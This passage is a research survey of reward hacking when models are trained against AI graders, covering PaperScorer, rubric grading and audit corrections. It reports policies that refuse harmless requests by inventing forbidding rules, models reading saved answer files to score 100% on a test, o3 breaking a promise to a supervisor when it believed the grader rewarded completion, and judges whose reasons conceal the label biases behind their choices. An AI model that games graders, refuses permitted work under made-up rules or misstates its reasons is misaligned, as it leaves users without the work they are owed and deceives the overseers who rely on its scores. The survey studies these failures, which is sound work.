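| Rater | Without preambles | With preambles |
|---|---|---|
| Grader used in training | 7.29 | 7.93 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 |
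| Human experts | 6.22 | 6.24 |

All four AI graders preferred the new answers, but people saw almost no difference. Across the three models, accuracy on mathematics and reasoning questions fell from 45.9% to 44.2%. The new answers were more neatly divided into paragraphs with headings, and Alazraki and colleagues suggest that this layout may explain the higher scores.

People also found the manipulation hard to detect. Sixteen annotators who knew about such attacks flagged 14% of the answers written with preambles, compared with 12% of untouched ones. An automatic filter for unusual wording missed 90% of the manipulated answers. Earlier attacks that added invented citations or stock phrases were much easier to spot than this one, in which the answering model wrote ordinary text throughout.

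Liu and colleagues, from Meta and Yale, found a stranger strategy when they trained policies against graders that had learned to imitate a larger model's scores on general user requests. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, soon gave lower scores to policies trained with graders that scored immediately, but its scores kept rising for policies trained with graders that reasoned first.

Liu and colleagues then read more than 100 outputs from one of these seemingly successful policies. The policy would refuse a harmless request, invent a rule that forbade it, mark the end of its answer, and add a note praising the refusal. The larger model gave these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. The policy also scored 89.6% on a separate creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, just above the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. If the researchers had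 relied only on a second AI grader, they would have recorded the training as a success.

Breaking a subjective judgement into smaller yes-or-no questions does not eliminate reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on open-ended medical and science questions. For each question, a grader checked the response against a list of criteria, marking each one yes or no, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. At intervals during training, the researchers took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met and counted how many a panel of three stronger AI models unanimously rejected.

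With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The grader often accepted a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for a point the response never stated.

This measure could rise even if hacking doesn't get worse, because a policy that has stopped improving earns few new credits legitimately, so the grader's errors make up a larger share of them. But the policy trained with the weaker grader also got worse on a separate medical benchmark, losing a quarter of its gain there after step 200, while the policy trained with the stronger grader kept improving.

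Even after training with the stronger grader, AI judges that did not see the criteria preferred the original model's answers overall. The trained model covered more points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues had found that their panel agreed with human graders about as much as human graders agreed with each other. That supports the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but the finding that the original model's answers were better overall still depends on AI judges.

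Training on AI verdicts can also produce work that people prefer. In a small blind comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of human annotators preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%, with ties in the rest. Four AI judges also preferred the trained model. The annotators weren't experts, so they may have liked some of the same surface features as the AI judges, but the result is evidence that some gains from AI graders are real.

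### Failures outside the grader

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running systems that repeatedly rewrote an AI model's instructions and kept the versions with better results. The systems reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and assessed code. Wahi sorts the failures by whether they arose in the judge, the metric, the labels or the optimiser's response to the score.

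| Source of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge | A grader gave a program 4 out of 5 for robustness, praising its conventional style. A human expert gave it 1 out of 5, because it never released memory and would eventually crash. |
| Metric | A rewrite deleted a grader's scoring instructions. The software replaced the missing scores with 3s, which happened to be closer to the reference scores, so the system chose that version. |
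| Labels | A data-import fault marked some unlawful contract clauses as acceptable. The system then deleted correct tax rules from its instructions so that its answers would match. |
| Optimiser | The system added the grader's favourite terms to every explanation. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model was no better at finding faults. |

Replacing the AI grader with a human would not have fixed the missing scores or the faulty labels. In another case, models found saved files containing the expected answers and scored 100% on a contract test. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%.

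Wahi also tried to improve the code-quality grader. Four rounds of changes to its instructions did not clearly increase how often it matched the reference scores. Making it write its reasons before its score raised exact matches from 42.6% to 51.9%, but that was only five more of the 54 programs, and a calibrated AI model had supplied 39 of the reference scores. The examples show how such systems can fail, but they are too few to establish how often each kind of failure occurs.

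### When a model follows the grader's wishes

A policy can learn to exploit a particular mistake by the grader without representing the grader at all. It can also learn a more general habit of working out what the grader will accept and producing that. This habit would be harder to remove, because correcting one of the grader's mistakes would leave it in place.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this habit in OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers used versions saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Ordinary behaviour can't reveal the habit when the grader and the developer want the same thing, so the researchers gave the model false beliefs about what each wanted.

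The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one test, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty, while the second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

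| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the earlier version to 78 in the later one, so the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it thought the grader would reward. Further training had not simply made it less honest, since the later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed the grader would reward honesty.

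Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in coding style, using documents about choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users and leadership and left the grader out, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that the documents had not just made later versions more responsive to any stated preference.

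They also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version trained to cheat on tests. Changing what the models believed the grader wanted shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. This suggests that learning to cheat on particular tests can make a model more attentive to graders in general.

The o3 versions had not been through safety training, so these rates don't describe the model that OpenAI released. The results also come from coding tasks, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader. A model trained mostly on AI verdicts about essays or advice might not develop the same habit, or might show it only in conversations that resemble its training.

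## Training AI reviewers on accept-or-reject decisions

A model trained to predict conference decisions can earn more by ignoring the papers than by judging them. Konan and colleagues trained the reinforcement learning version of PaperScorer, their family of AI reviewers, with the reward described earlier, 0.8 for a correct prediction and 0.2 for format. If a conference accepts 30% of its papers, always answering "reject" earns

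0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 = 0.76.

Now take a reviewer that recognises 69% of the accepted papers and 67% of the rejected ones, about as well as the best version of PaperScorer does. It is right about 0.3 × 69% + 0.7 × 67%, or 67.6%, of all papers, and earns

0.8 × 0.676 + 0.2 ≈ 0.74.

The constant answer wins, although it carries no information about any paper. To see when judging pays, let a be the conference's acceptance rate, T the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts, and F the share of rejected papers that it accepts by mistake. The reviewer earns more than a constant "reject" only if

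aT > (1 − a)F,

which means that more than half of its "accept" verdicts must be right. With T = 0.69 and F = 0.33, that happens only at conferences that accept more than about 32% of papers.

| Strategy | Reward if 30% of papers are accepted | Reward if 50% are accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Always reject | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Always accept | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Recognise 69% of accepts and 67% of rejects | 0.74 | 0.74 |
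| Always right | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Konan and colleagues trained on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. This balance makes judging each paper a better strategy than always giving the same answer. It also makes always accepting and always rejecting equally good strategies, which later caused trouble.

### Clues that give away the decision

The base rate is only one way to predict a decision without assessing the paper, and Konan and colleagues found others in earlier collections of papers. In a set of 2022 papers used for an AI reviewer from the company Sakana, authors' names were visible on every accepted paper but on only 0.6% of the rejected ones, because the accepted papers were final published versions. A program that looked for names would be right more than 99% of the time. In the 2024 papers of another collection, DeepReview, traces of the original typesetting code remained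 in 78.7% of accepted papers and 41.2% of rejected ones. Given equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, a rule that accepted any paper with such traces would be right about 69% of the time, which is as good as PaperScorer's best result on ICLR papers.

Konan and colleagues tried to clean up the papers from ICLR 2024, where only the final versions of accepted papers were public. They removed the names and blanked out the same areas on images of the pages. A model given the images still predicted decisions suspiciously well. The introductions of accepted papers began at a different height on the page, probably because the final versions included a list of authors, so Konan and colleagues left that year out.

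Their ICLR collection has 24,888 papers from 2020 to 2026, half of them accepted. They removed names, affiliations, acknowledgements, links to code and everything from the references onwards. None of the clues they tested for appeared in more than 2% of the papers they kept. This check could miss clues they hadn't thought of, and the ICLR 2024 papers show that a leftover clue can be very small.

A second collection has 83,656 machine-learning preprints written in the templates of various conferences. Konan and colleagues counted a preprint as accepted if it appeared in the conference's proceedings and rejected otherwise. These labels are less reliable, since a preprint missing from the proceedings may never have been submitted.

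### What supervised training achieved

Supervised training shows the model a paper and raises the probability of the correct word, "Accept" or "Reject". Konan and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models, some on the text of each paper and others on images of its pages. The table shows results on ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, with equal numbers of accepts and rejects, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

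| Model | Correct | Accepted papers recognised | Rejected papers recognised | Share of papers it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, images | 68.3% | 69% | 67% | 50.9% |
| Supervised, text | 66.0% | 63% | 69% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose model | 65.6% | 67% | 65% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, images | 55.0% | 78% | 32% | 73.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, text | 56.1% | 99% | 13% | 93.2% |
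| Before reinforcement learning, images | 50.1% | 100% | 1% | 99.5% |
| Before reinforcement learning, text | 50.1% | 99% | 1% | 99.3% |

The supervised results suggest that a model can learn something useful from accept-or-reject labels. The best model did clearly better than a baseline that counted words, figures and references, which reached 61%, but it remained well below the estimated ceiling of 80%. Although the model was never given reviewers' scores, its estimates had a correlation of 0.48 with their average ratings, the highest of any system compared. On 678 papers from ICLR 2025, its estimates predicted later citations about as well as the reviewers' ratings did, with correlations of 0.25 and 0.26 respectively.

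On the preprints, the best model reached 77.5% accuracy. This may be partly because authors often uploaded accepted papers after the review, so the text can include improvements that the committee asked for. The models also learned different things from different collections. The image model trained on ICLR papers was right about only 64% of the preprints and wrongly rejected half of the accepted ones. Adjusting its threshold reduced one kind of error but increased the other, and did not make it more accurate.

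PaperScorer was most accurate on the papers that reviewers had rated very low or very high. On papers with middling ratings, which are the ones a conference would most want help with, it and every other model did little better than chance. This fits the NeurIPS experiments, in which committees often disagreed about borderline papers.

The model's confidence indicates when to trust its predictions. After Konan and colleagues rescaled the model's probabilities, those probabilities matched how often it was right. It was at least 70% confident about roughly a third of the ICLR papers, and nearly 80% of those predictions were correct.

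Performance looks worse at a real conference's acceptance rate. In a more natural sample of ICLR papers, about 31% of which were accepted, PaperScorer's "accept" verdicts were right 47% of the time and its "reject" verdicts 82% of the time. Because fewer than half of its accepts were right, it was less accurate than a constant "reject" would have been, at about 65.6% compared with about 68.7%. Its verdicts were still informative, since a paper that PaperScorer accepted was more than twice as likely to have been accepted by the conference as one that it rejected. A developer who wanted accuracy could have it accept only papers with an estimated chance of acceptance above one half, while a conference looking for promising papers might prefer the lower threshold.

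Accuracy can mislead for the same reason when a developer combines two judges. Konan and colleagues gave PaperScorer's verdicts to Claude Code, an AI agent, as it reviewed 500 papers, 30% of which had been accepted. The agent's accuracy rose from 63.0% to 70.6%, slightly above PaperScorer's 69.6%. Always answering "reject" would have scored 70.0%, just three fewer correct decisions than the agent made.

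### Why reinforcement learning learned so little

The reinforcement learning models were trained on the same decisions as the supervised ones but wrote out their reasoning before answering. Their final accuracy was only five or six percentage points above chance, and the text model accepted 93% of papers. The models' probabilities ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one just 52% of the time, compared with 74% for the supervised image model.

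The reward still rose during training, partly because the model earned points for using the required format, which many early answers lacked. On balanced data, a model that always accepts and never uses the format earns 0.4 on average. If it learns only the format, it earns 0.6. The final text model, with 56.1% of its verdicts correct, would earn about 0.65. Formatting accounts for four fifths of the gain in this example, so a developer who watched only the total reward would see steady progress and miss that the model still accepted almost everything. Konan and colleagues found the problem by tracking accepted and rejected papers separately.

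Such models often learn format first. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes training an AI reviewer with separate rewards for format and correct tool use, both of which were close to their maximum within the first 100 steps. The developers kept these rewards because they feared that the model would otherwise lose these abilities and training would collapse. Charting each part of the reward separately would let developers keep these rewards without mistaking early gains in format and tool use for better accept-or-reject decisions.

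The format reward hid the failure but probably did not cause it. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so once every answer has the right format, the 0.2 format reward cancels out. A more likely cause is that the untrained models almost always gave the same verdict each time they reviewed a paper. Konan and colleagues sampled eight answers per paper, and the text model accepted 99.3% of papers at the start. If that rate was the same for every paper, only about one group in twenty would contain a "reject". In the other groups, every verdict would be the same, so GRPO could learn nothing from the decision.

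Balancing the data made it harder for the model to stop giving every paper the same answer. When half the papers are accepted, an occasional "reject" is rewarded as often as it is penalised, unless the model can already pick out rejected papers better than chance. Always accepting and always rejecting earn the same average reward of 0.6, so training doesn't push the model away from whichever answer it starts with. With the natural acceptance rate of 30%, training would have pushed it towards rejecting everything. Supervised training avoids the problem because it raises the probability of the correct word even if the model would never have produced it.

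Konan and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of learning long chains of reasoning from one noisy bit per paper. They also write that the bias towards acceptance grew stronger during training, but this seems to conflict with their main results, in which both trained models accepted fewer papers than the untrained ones. Either way, the models already gave a constant answer before training, rather than learning it as a trick, and the reward did little to discourage it.

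### Rewarding ratings and written reviews

Reinforcement learning has worked better with a richer reward and a better starting point. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a full review and a rating from 1 to 10. They first trained it on existing reviews, then used a reward with two equally weighted halves. One half combined a penalty for missing sections with a measure of how close the model's rating ŝ came to the average human rating s:

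exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²).

The first half of the reward is 1 when the ratings match exactly and falls smoothly as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. If σ were 1, a rating one point off would score 0.61 and a rating two points off would score 0.14. The other half was a yes-or-no verdict from an AI grader, which compared the model's review with a reference review and gave 1 if it preferred the model's.

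A graded reward also has a base-rate problem. Many of the human ratings lay between 5 and 6, so a model could earn a high reward by keeping its ratings near the middle. When Zeng and colleagues skipped the supervised stage, the model's ratings collapsed to around 6 for most papers. Using fewer papers with middling ratings helped only partly, but when they included the supervised stage as well, the ratings spread across the whole scale.

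On 472 papers from ICLR 2025, reinforcement learning reduced the average squared error of the ratings only from 2.83 to 2.59, but it raised the correlation between the model's ranking of papers and the human ranking from 0.34 to 0.63. A model could not achieve that correlation by giving every paper the same rating. Konan and colleagues started reinforcement learning from untrained models, so starting with supervised training might have made their version work too.

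Matching the ratings did not make the reviews better. When Zeng and colleagues removed the AI grader from the reward, the reviews became generic. Another AI model scored their analytical depth at 3.96 out of 5, compared with 3.99 before reinforcement learning and 4.18 with the full reward. Developers who reward only the verdict should therefore expect it to improve without the rest of the review improving.

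The evidence that the full reward produced better reviews is weaker, because an AI model supplied all the quality scores. The experiments with preambles showed that several AI graders can score a model's new answers higher when people see no difference. Training also lasted only 15 steps, which gave the model little time to find the grader's weaknesses. A later system, *ProReviewer* (2026), adds rewards for technical depth and for criticism tied to specific parts of the paper, which an AI grader also scores. *PaperCritic* (2026) rewards the soundness, substance and coverage of individual criticisms instead of the decision.

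### How a reviewer sets its standard

AI reviewers differ widely in how good a paper has to be before they accept it. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six recent models rate the same 150 submissions to ICLR 2027. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave at least a weak accept to 7% of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 17%, Gemini 4 Argon to 80%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 99%. If a conference took such verdicts at face value, its acceptance rate would depend on which model it used. The models also disagreed about which papers were better, with rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.15 to 0.66.

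The ratio of accepted to rejected papers in the training data can change how readily a model accepts papers. When Konan and colleagues trained supervised models on the natural mix of decisions, the models rejected too readily. The ICLR text model's rate of correctly identifying accepted papers was 34.5 percentage points lower than its rate for rejected papers. With balanced training data, the gap was 6.6 points.

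A few examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any training. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. They changed only the four worked examples in the judge's prompt. Two people and an AI tiebreaker accepted 56.5% of one set of 200 answers.

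| Examples marked "yes" | Answers the judge accepted | Good answers accepted (T) | Bad answers accepted (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four | 58.0% | 73% | 38% |
| Two of four (two sets of examples) | 55.0–55.5% | 63–68% | 38–46% |
| Three of four | 86.0% | 94% | 76% |

The judge accepted more good answers with mostly "yes" examples than with mostly "no" examples, but it also accepted twice as many bad ones. The rate of accepting good answers divided by the rate of accepting bad ones (T/F), which determines how much selection improves the work, fell from 1.9 to 1.2. The pattern was the same on a second set of questions, where the judge's acceptance rate was about 20 points above the human level.

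Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the effect goes in only one direction, because mostly "no" examples did not make the judge stricter. Their evidence is thin, because they tested one set of examples with each kind of imbalance, and the set with mostly "yes" examples also had a different mix of question types. Konan and colleagues' prompting experiments suggest that the direction depends on the model and on how lopsided the examples are. Their untrained text model accepted nearly every paper when the prompt had no examples, but rejected about 98% of papers after they added two examples of rejected papers. It was right half the time in both cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed when given the same kind of prompt.

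A biased standard does less harm if a conference uses the model only to rank papers. But a developer who uses the model's verdicts as a reward cannot ignore the bias, because a policy can learn almost nothing from a judge that accepts 99% of outputs.

### Appearance and small edits

PaperScorer loses little accuracy when a paper's text is hard to read. Konan and colleagues shrank the pages of each paper and tiled them into a single image. An untrained version of the model could then copy out only about 30% of the words, compared with about 80% from full-size pages. A model trained on the shrunken images was right 66.1% of the time, 2.2 points less than with full-size pages. Konan and colleagues suspect that much of the signal lies in a paper's overall look, such as its layout and figures, though they cannot separate its effect from that of the words that remained readable. A polished layout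 may accompany careful research, but authors can improve it without improving the research.

They also tested how far rewriting could raise the text model's estimate. An AI agent revised sections of 30 borderline papers and received the new estimate after each revision, but was not allowed to change numerical results. Its edits to the discussion and experiments sections had the largest effects. The gains levelled off before the estimate reached a confident prediction of acceptance, which suggests that rewriting alone could raise a borderline paper's estimate by only a limited amount.

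*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (Yang and Wang, 2026) examined whether two released PaperScorer text models, one trained on ICLR papers and the other on the preprints, reward the same edits. A language model rewrote individual paragraphs of 198 papers to make them more convincing. Automatic checks discarded any rewrite that changed facts, numbers or the strength of a claim, leaving 3,321 rewrites.

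The two models' scores for the original papers had a rank correlation of 0.603, but the models barely agreed on which rewrites of a paper raised its score most (average correlation 0.047). When one model picked the best of five rewrites, the other scored that pick no higher than a random rewrite. Even when a model scored its own pick, the gain was only 1.8 points out of 100 for one model and 1.3 for the other.

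The lack of transfer here is surprising, because rewriting a paper for a general-purpose AI reviewer often raised its score with other reviewers too. Those rewrites covered whole abstracts or papers and could change the emphasis of the claims, whereas Yang and Wang allowed much smaller changes. Their rewrites may have differed too little in quality for the two models' scores to agree. The score changes were tiny, and adding a single space to a paper moved its score about half as much as an ordinary rewrite. When Yang and Wang instead scrambled one paragraph at a time, the models' scores agreed somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.226.

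A predictor's good results on existing outputs are weak evidence of how it would behave as a reward in training, as with Meta's predictor of heart reactions. The ICLR model and the preprint model would seem nearly interchangeable on existing papers, but a writing model trained against one could learn habits that the other does not reward. On edits this small, some of those habits might be little more than formatting.

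### Reasons that leave out the cause

Asking a judge to explain its choice may not reveal that it used a shortcut. In Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah's *The Silent Judge* (2025), two models chose between pairs of answers and gave a short reason. The researchers attached made-up labels to the answers and then swapped them. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the second was labelled 1950, but only 42% of the time with the dates reversed. In their reasons, both models wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness and never mentioned the labels.

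*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found a few exceptions. It tested six models with labels for date, source, education, age, gender and ethnicity. On factual questions, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the date in about half of the reasons they gave, but swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 percentage points. They almost never mentioned the date on creative writing. Swapping the dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date.

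Judges can reasonably consider the date of an answer to a factual question, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date, but doing so is harder to defend for a short story. The judges could also give only a brief reason, and all six are now old models. But newer models also respond to information outside the work. Leysen and colleagues changed only the authors' statement about how they used AI. All six of their AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything. Three of them, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave significantly lower ratings when it said that an AI agent had run the experiments and drafted the paper under the authors' supervision. Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. If conferences used such reviewers, authors who relied heavily on AI would have a reason to say less about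 it.

An AI judge's explanation can change even when its verdict does not. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave AI judges pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless labels. The judges' reasons shifted towards whatever the labels suggested. The judges were more stable when they had to write down evidence for each criterion first and then score the summaries from those notes alone.

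PaperScorer's supervised models give no reasons for their verdicts, so a reviewing system that uses them has to get reasons elsewhere. In an experiment by Konan and colleagues, Claude Code received PaperScorer's verdict and confidence before writing its review, and was told to trust the verdict more when the confidence was high. An AI grader rated the resulting reviews slightly closer to human ones, at 4.33 out of 5 compared with 4.28. But the agent was partly explaining another model's verdict, which may have been a response to the paper's layout. Konan and colleagues warn that such explanations can be invented. An author could address every criticism in the review without changing what had lowered the score.

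## Audits, finer-grained labels and other corrections

A judge's verdicts don't show which accepted outputs are errors, so any correction needs outside information. This can come from careful checks of a few outputs, smaller questions that people answer more consistently, a written account of what the model has learned, or examples that experts prepare. Using outside information can still backfire, as it did when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations.

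### Correcting training with audits

In Moya and colleagues' method, an audit reveals whether one accepted output is really good, and the results change the direction of training. Let g be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the rate of accepted errors fastest. Ordinary training moves along g. The simplest correction estimates h from the audited errors and subtracts a multiple of it:

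change = g − λh,

where λ sets the strength of the correction. But good answers and errors depend on the same parameters, so a step away from the errors can also be a step away from good work. Moya and colleagues therefore subtract only the part of h that is at right angles to g:

change = g − λh⊥, where h⊥ = h − (g·h / ‖g‖²) g.

Projected audit correction subtracts h⊥, which does not change how fast acceptance is rising at that moment. Every accepted output is either good or an error, so if the correction lowers the rate of accepted errors, it raises the rate of good work by the same amount. This assumes that the judge accepts all good work.

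Accepted errors fall and good work rises whenever

λ‖h⊥‖² > g·h.

The left side is the rate at which the correction removes errors, and the right side is the rate at which ordinary training adds them. Suppose ordinary training would soon raise acceptance by three percentage points, two of which are errors. If the correction removes five points of errors, errors fall by a net three points, good work rises by six, and acceptance still rises by three. But if h points exactly along g, h⊥ is zero and the correction does nothing, no matter how many outputs the developer audits.

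Moya and colleagues also limit how large the hacked share q can be after training for a time t:

q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here D is the strongest pressure towards errors during training, and κ is a lower bound on how effective the correction remains. If D = 0.4 and λκ = 2, the limit approaches 5%, whatever the initial hacked share. The proof assumes that the audits cover every error the model produces.

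Moya and colleagues tested the method in the artificial setting with eight prompts, starting with equal shares of good, wrongly accepted and rejected responses. Ordinary training increased the share of wrongly accepted responses. The simple correction at first reduced both wrongly accepted and good responses, while the projected correction reduced wrongly accepted responses and increased good ones throughout. The researchers had chosen the features so that the simple correction would reduce good responses at first, so the test shows that projection can help, but not how often it is needed.

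In the same setting, they also tried auditing only a fixed list of responses. When the list was short, the final rate of accepted errors stayed high because the same errors went unchecked throughout training.

In the other experiment, the language model had to replace six digits, and copying a hint in the prompt earned full reward. The table gives averages over five runs, except for the first row, which is the shared starting point.

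| Training | Accepted outputs audited | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Simple correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Both corrections reversed the hacking, and the simple one ended slightly ahead. Projection mainly saved time. After five of the twenty rounds, the projected correction had reached 85.0% correct on a separate set of prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simple one.

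The results with partial audits matter most in practice, because a developer with correct labels for nearly every output could train on those labels directly. When Moya and colleagues audited a random quarter of the accepted outputs, the number of audits per run fell from about 293 to 72. They counted each error they found four times, which gives the right direction on average but with more noise.

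That is still a lot of checking for a run of 320 outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training involved over five million outputs. If the judge had accepted half of them, auditing a quarter of those would mean more than 600,000 audits, or over 100,000 hours of work at ten minutes each. A long run could probably use a smaller share, but Moya and colleagues did not audit less than a quarter with the language model.

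### Who can audit an opinion?

Unlike digit replacement, a judgement of "good enough" has no answer key. An auditor can still check any factual parts of the verdict, such as whether a restaurant has the booking, a proof holds or code works on inputs the rater never tried. For the rest, an audit is a second opinion from someone with more time, and the disagreements in TASTE suggest that this would settle only some cases.

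We can work out from Moya and colleagues' equations what an unreliable auditor does to the correction. Suppose the auditor flags a share a of the accepted errors and a share b of the good outputs, with mistakes falling at random within each group. The direction estimated from the flagged outputs is then ah + b(g − h), since g − h is the direction that raises good work. Projection removes the part along g and leaves

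(a − b) h⊥.

An auditor's mistakes weaken the correction. An auditor who flags 77% of errors and 23% of good outputs leaves 54% of its strength, and one who flags 53% of errors and 47% of good outputs leaves 6%. If the auditor flags a larger share of good outputs than of errors, the correction reverses and trains the model towards errors. Rad and colleagues found the same pattern for judges.

Repeated mistakes by the auditor are worse, because the model can learn to exploit them. The correction moves probability from the flagged outputs to the other accepted ones, which include any errors the auditor always misses. For example, an auditor who shares the judge's preference for long papers would not correct that bias. For the same reason, a developer should choose outputs to audit at random, and only after the model has written them. The method offers no protection against errors in any kind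 of accepted output that has no chance of being audited.

### Judging single criticisms

Two reviewers who disagree about whether a paper is good enough may still agree that one of its central claims lacks evidence. *PaperCritic* builds on this by training an AI reviewer that lists criticisms and gives no overall verdict. A criticism y is sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim, or the central evidence for it, may not hold. Both judgements are 0 or 1, and

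Q(y) = Sound(y) × Substantive(y).

A review's precision is the share of its criticisms with Q = 1. Its recall is the share of known good criticisms of the same paper that it covers. The reward combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a review makes eight criticisms, four of them good, and covers three of five known concerns. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is about 0.55. A review that made a single safe point would have perfect precision but cover only one of the five concerns, so its F1 score would be about 0.33.

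The training data contain 23,215 criticisms of 989 papers submitted to ICLR. Human reviewers wrote 62% of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. A later model, GPT-5.4, labelled every criticism and classed 27% as both sound and substantive.

To check these labels, three doctoral students independently rated 226 criticisms of seven papers. GPT-5.4 agreed with the students about as well as they agreed with each other on whether a criticism was both sound and substantive. The average correlation was 0.624 between a student and GPT-5.4, and 0.597 between two students.

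If two raters each approve 27% of criticisms and their judgements have a correlation of 0.6, one would reject about 29% of the criticisms the other approved. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers in 2021, the equivalent figure was 51%, and the correlation between their decisions was only about 0.34. People therefore seem to answer smaller questions more consistently, although this comparison is between three students who had written definitions and hundreds of reviewers who did not.

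The labels may be biased towards AI criticisms. The published shares imply that GPT-5.4 approved about 52% of the criticisms by GPT-5.2 but only about 12% of those by human reviewers. The AI criticisms may have been better, since human reviewers also comment on much besides soundness. But GPT-5.4 may also favour the style of a closely related model. This check can't rule that out, because its agreement figures combine both kinds of criticism.

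PaperCritic is a 4-billion-parameter model trained first to imitate the approved criticisms and then with GRPO on the F1 reward. The comparison covered four other ways of training the same base model: imitation alone, learning from pairs of better and worse reviews, a reward for reviews that an AI judge rated above a human review, and a reward for sharing words with a reference review. GPT-5.4 did the grading, and the scores are averages over 100 test papers.

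| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, untrained | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| Four other training methods | 20.6–24.9 | 25.6–35.2 | 16.6–23.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |

PaperCritic's advantage over the other training methods is large, but its lead over DeepSeek's model is less certain, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +12.6 points. Claude Opus 5 found more of the known concerns than PaperCritic, but more of its criticisms failed the test. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as grader, PaperCritic led both models by about 11 points, so the result does not depend only on GPT-5.4's preferences.

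The reward still comes from AI judges, and the one for soundness was weak. This small model was trained to copy GPT-5.4's soundness ratings, but its scores correlated with them at only 0.407. Replacing it with an untrained copy lowered PaperCritic's precision to 20.4. When part of the reward was removed, the reviewer did much worse on what that part had measured. Removing the coverage reward raised precision to 65.0 but lowered recall to 10.3. Removing the soundness judge left recall at 53.0 but lowered precision to 13.1.

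Training also narrowed the reviewer's style. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its criticisms after the imitation stage and in 71.9% of them after reinforcement learning. "But it is unclear that" rose from 0.3% to 41.9%. GPT-5.4 judged criticisms with "can you" to be sound 15.5 percentage points more often than those without it.

A question such as "can you provide quantitative evidence" contains few claims that a judge could reject. Cursor's Composer similarly escaped penalties by asking questions instead of editing. Still, reviewers are often right to ask for missing evidence, and these criticisms also matched known concerns slightly more often. People would have to judge whether the questions are worth answering to tell useful requests from evasive ones. So far, seven experts have each compared PaperCritic's review of one paper with DeepSeek's, and five preferred PaperCritic's.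 Chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to PaperCritic 23% of the time.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* argues for removing AI judges from the reward because different models and prompts give inconsistent scores. Its reward measures how closely a review matches expert reviews in meaning, whether it has the required sections, and whether the papers it cites appear in the log of the reviewer's own searches. The citation check is the most reliable of the three because a program can run it and invented references fail. But it confirms only that a search returned the paper, so a reviewer could attach a real but irrelevant citation to a weak criticism.

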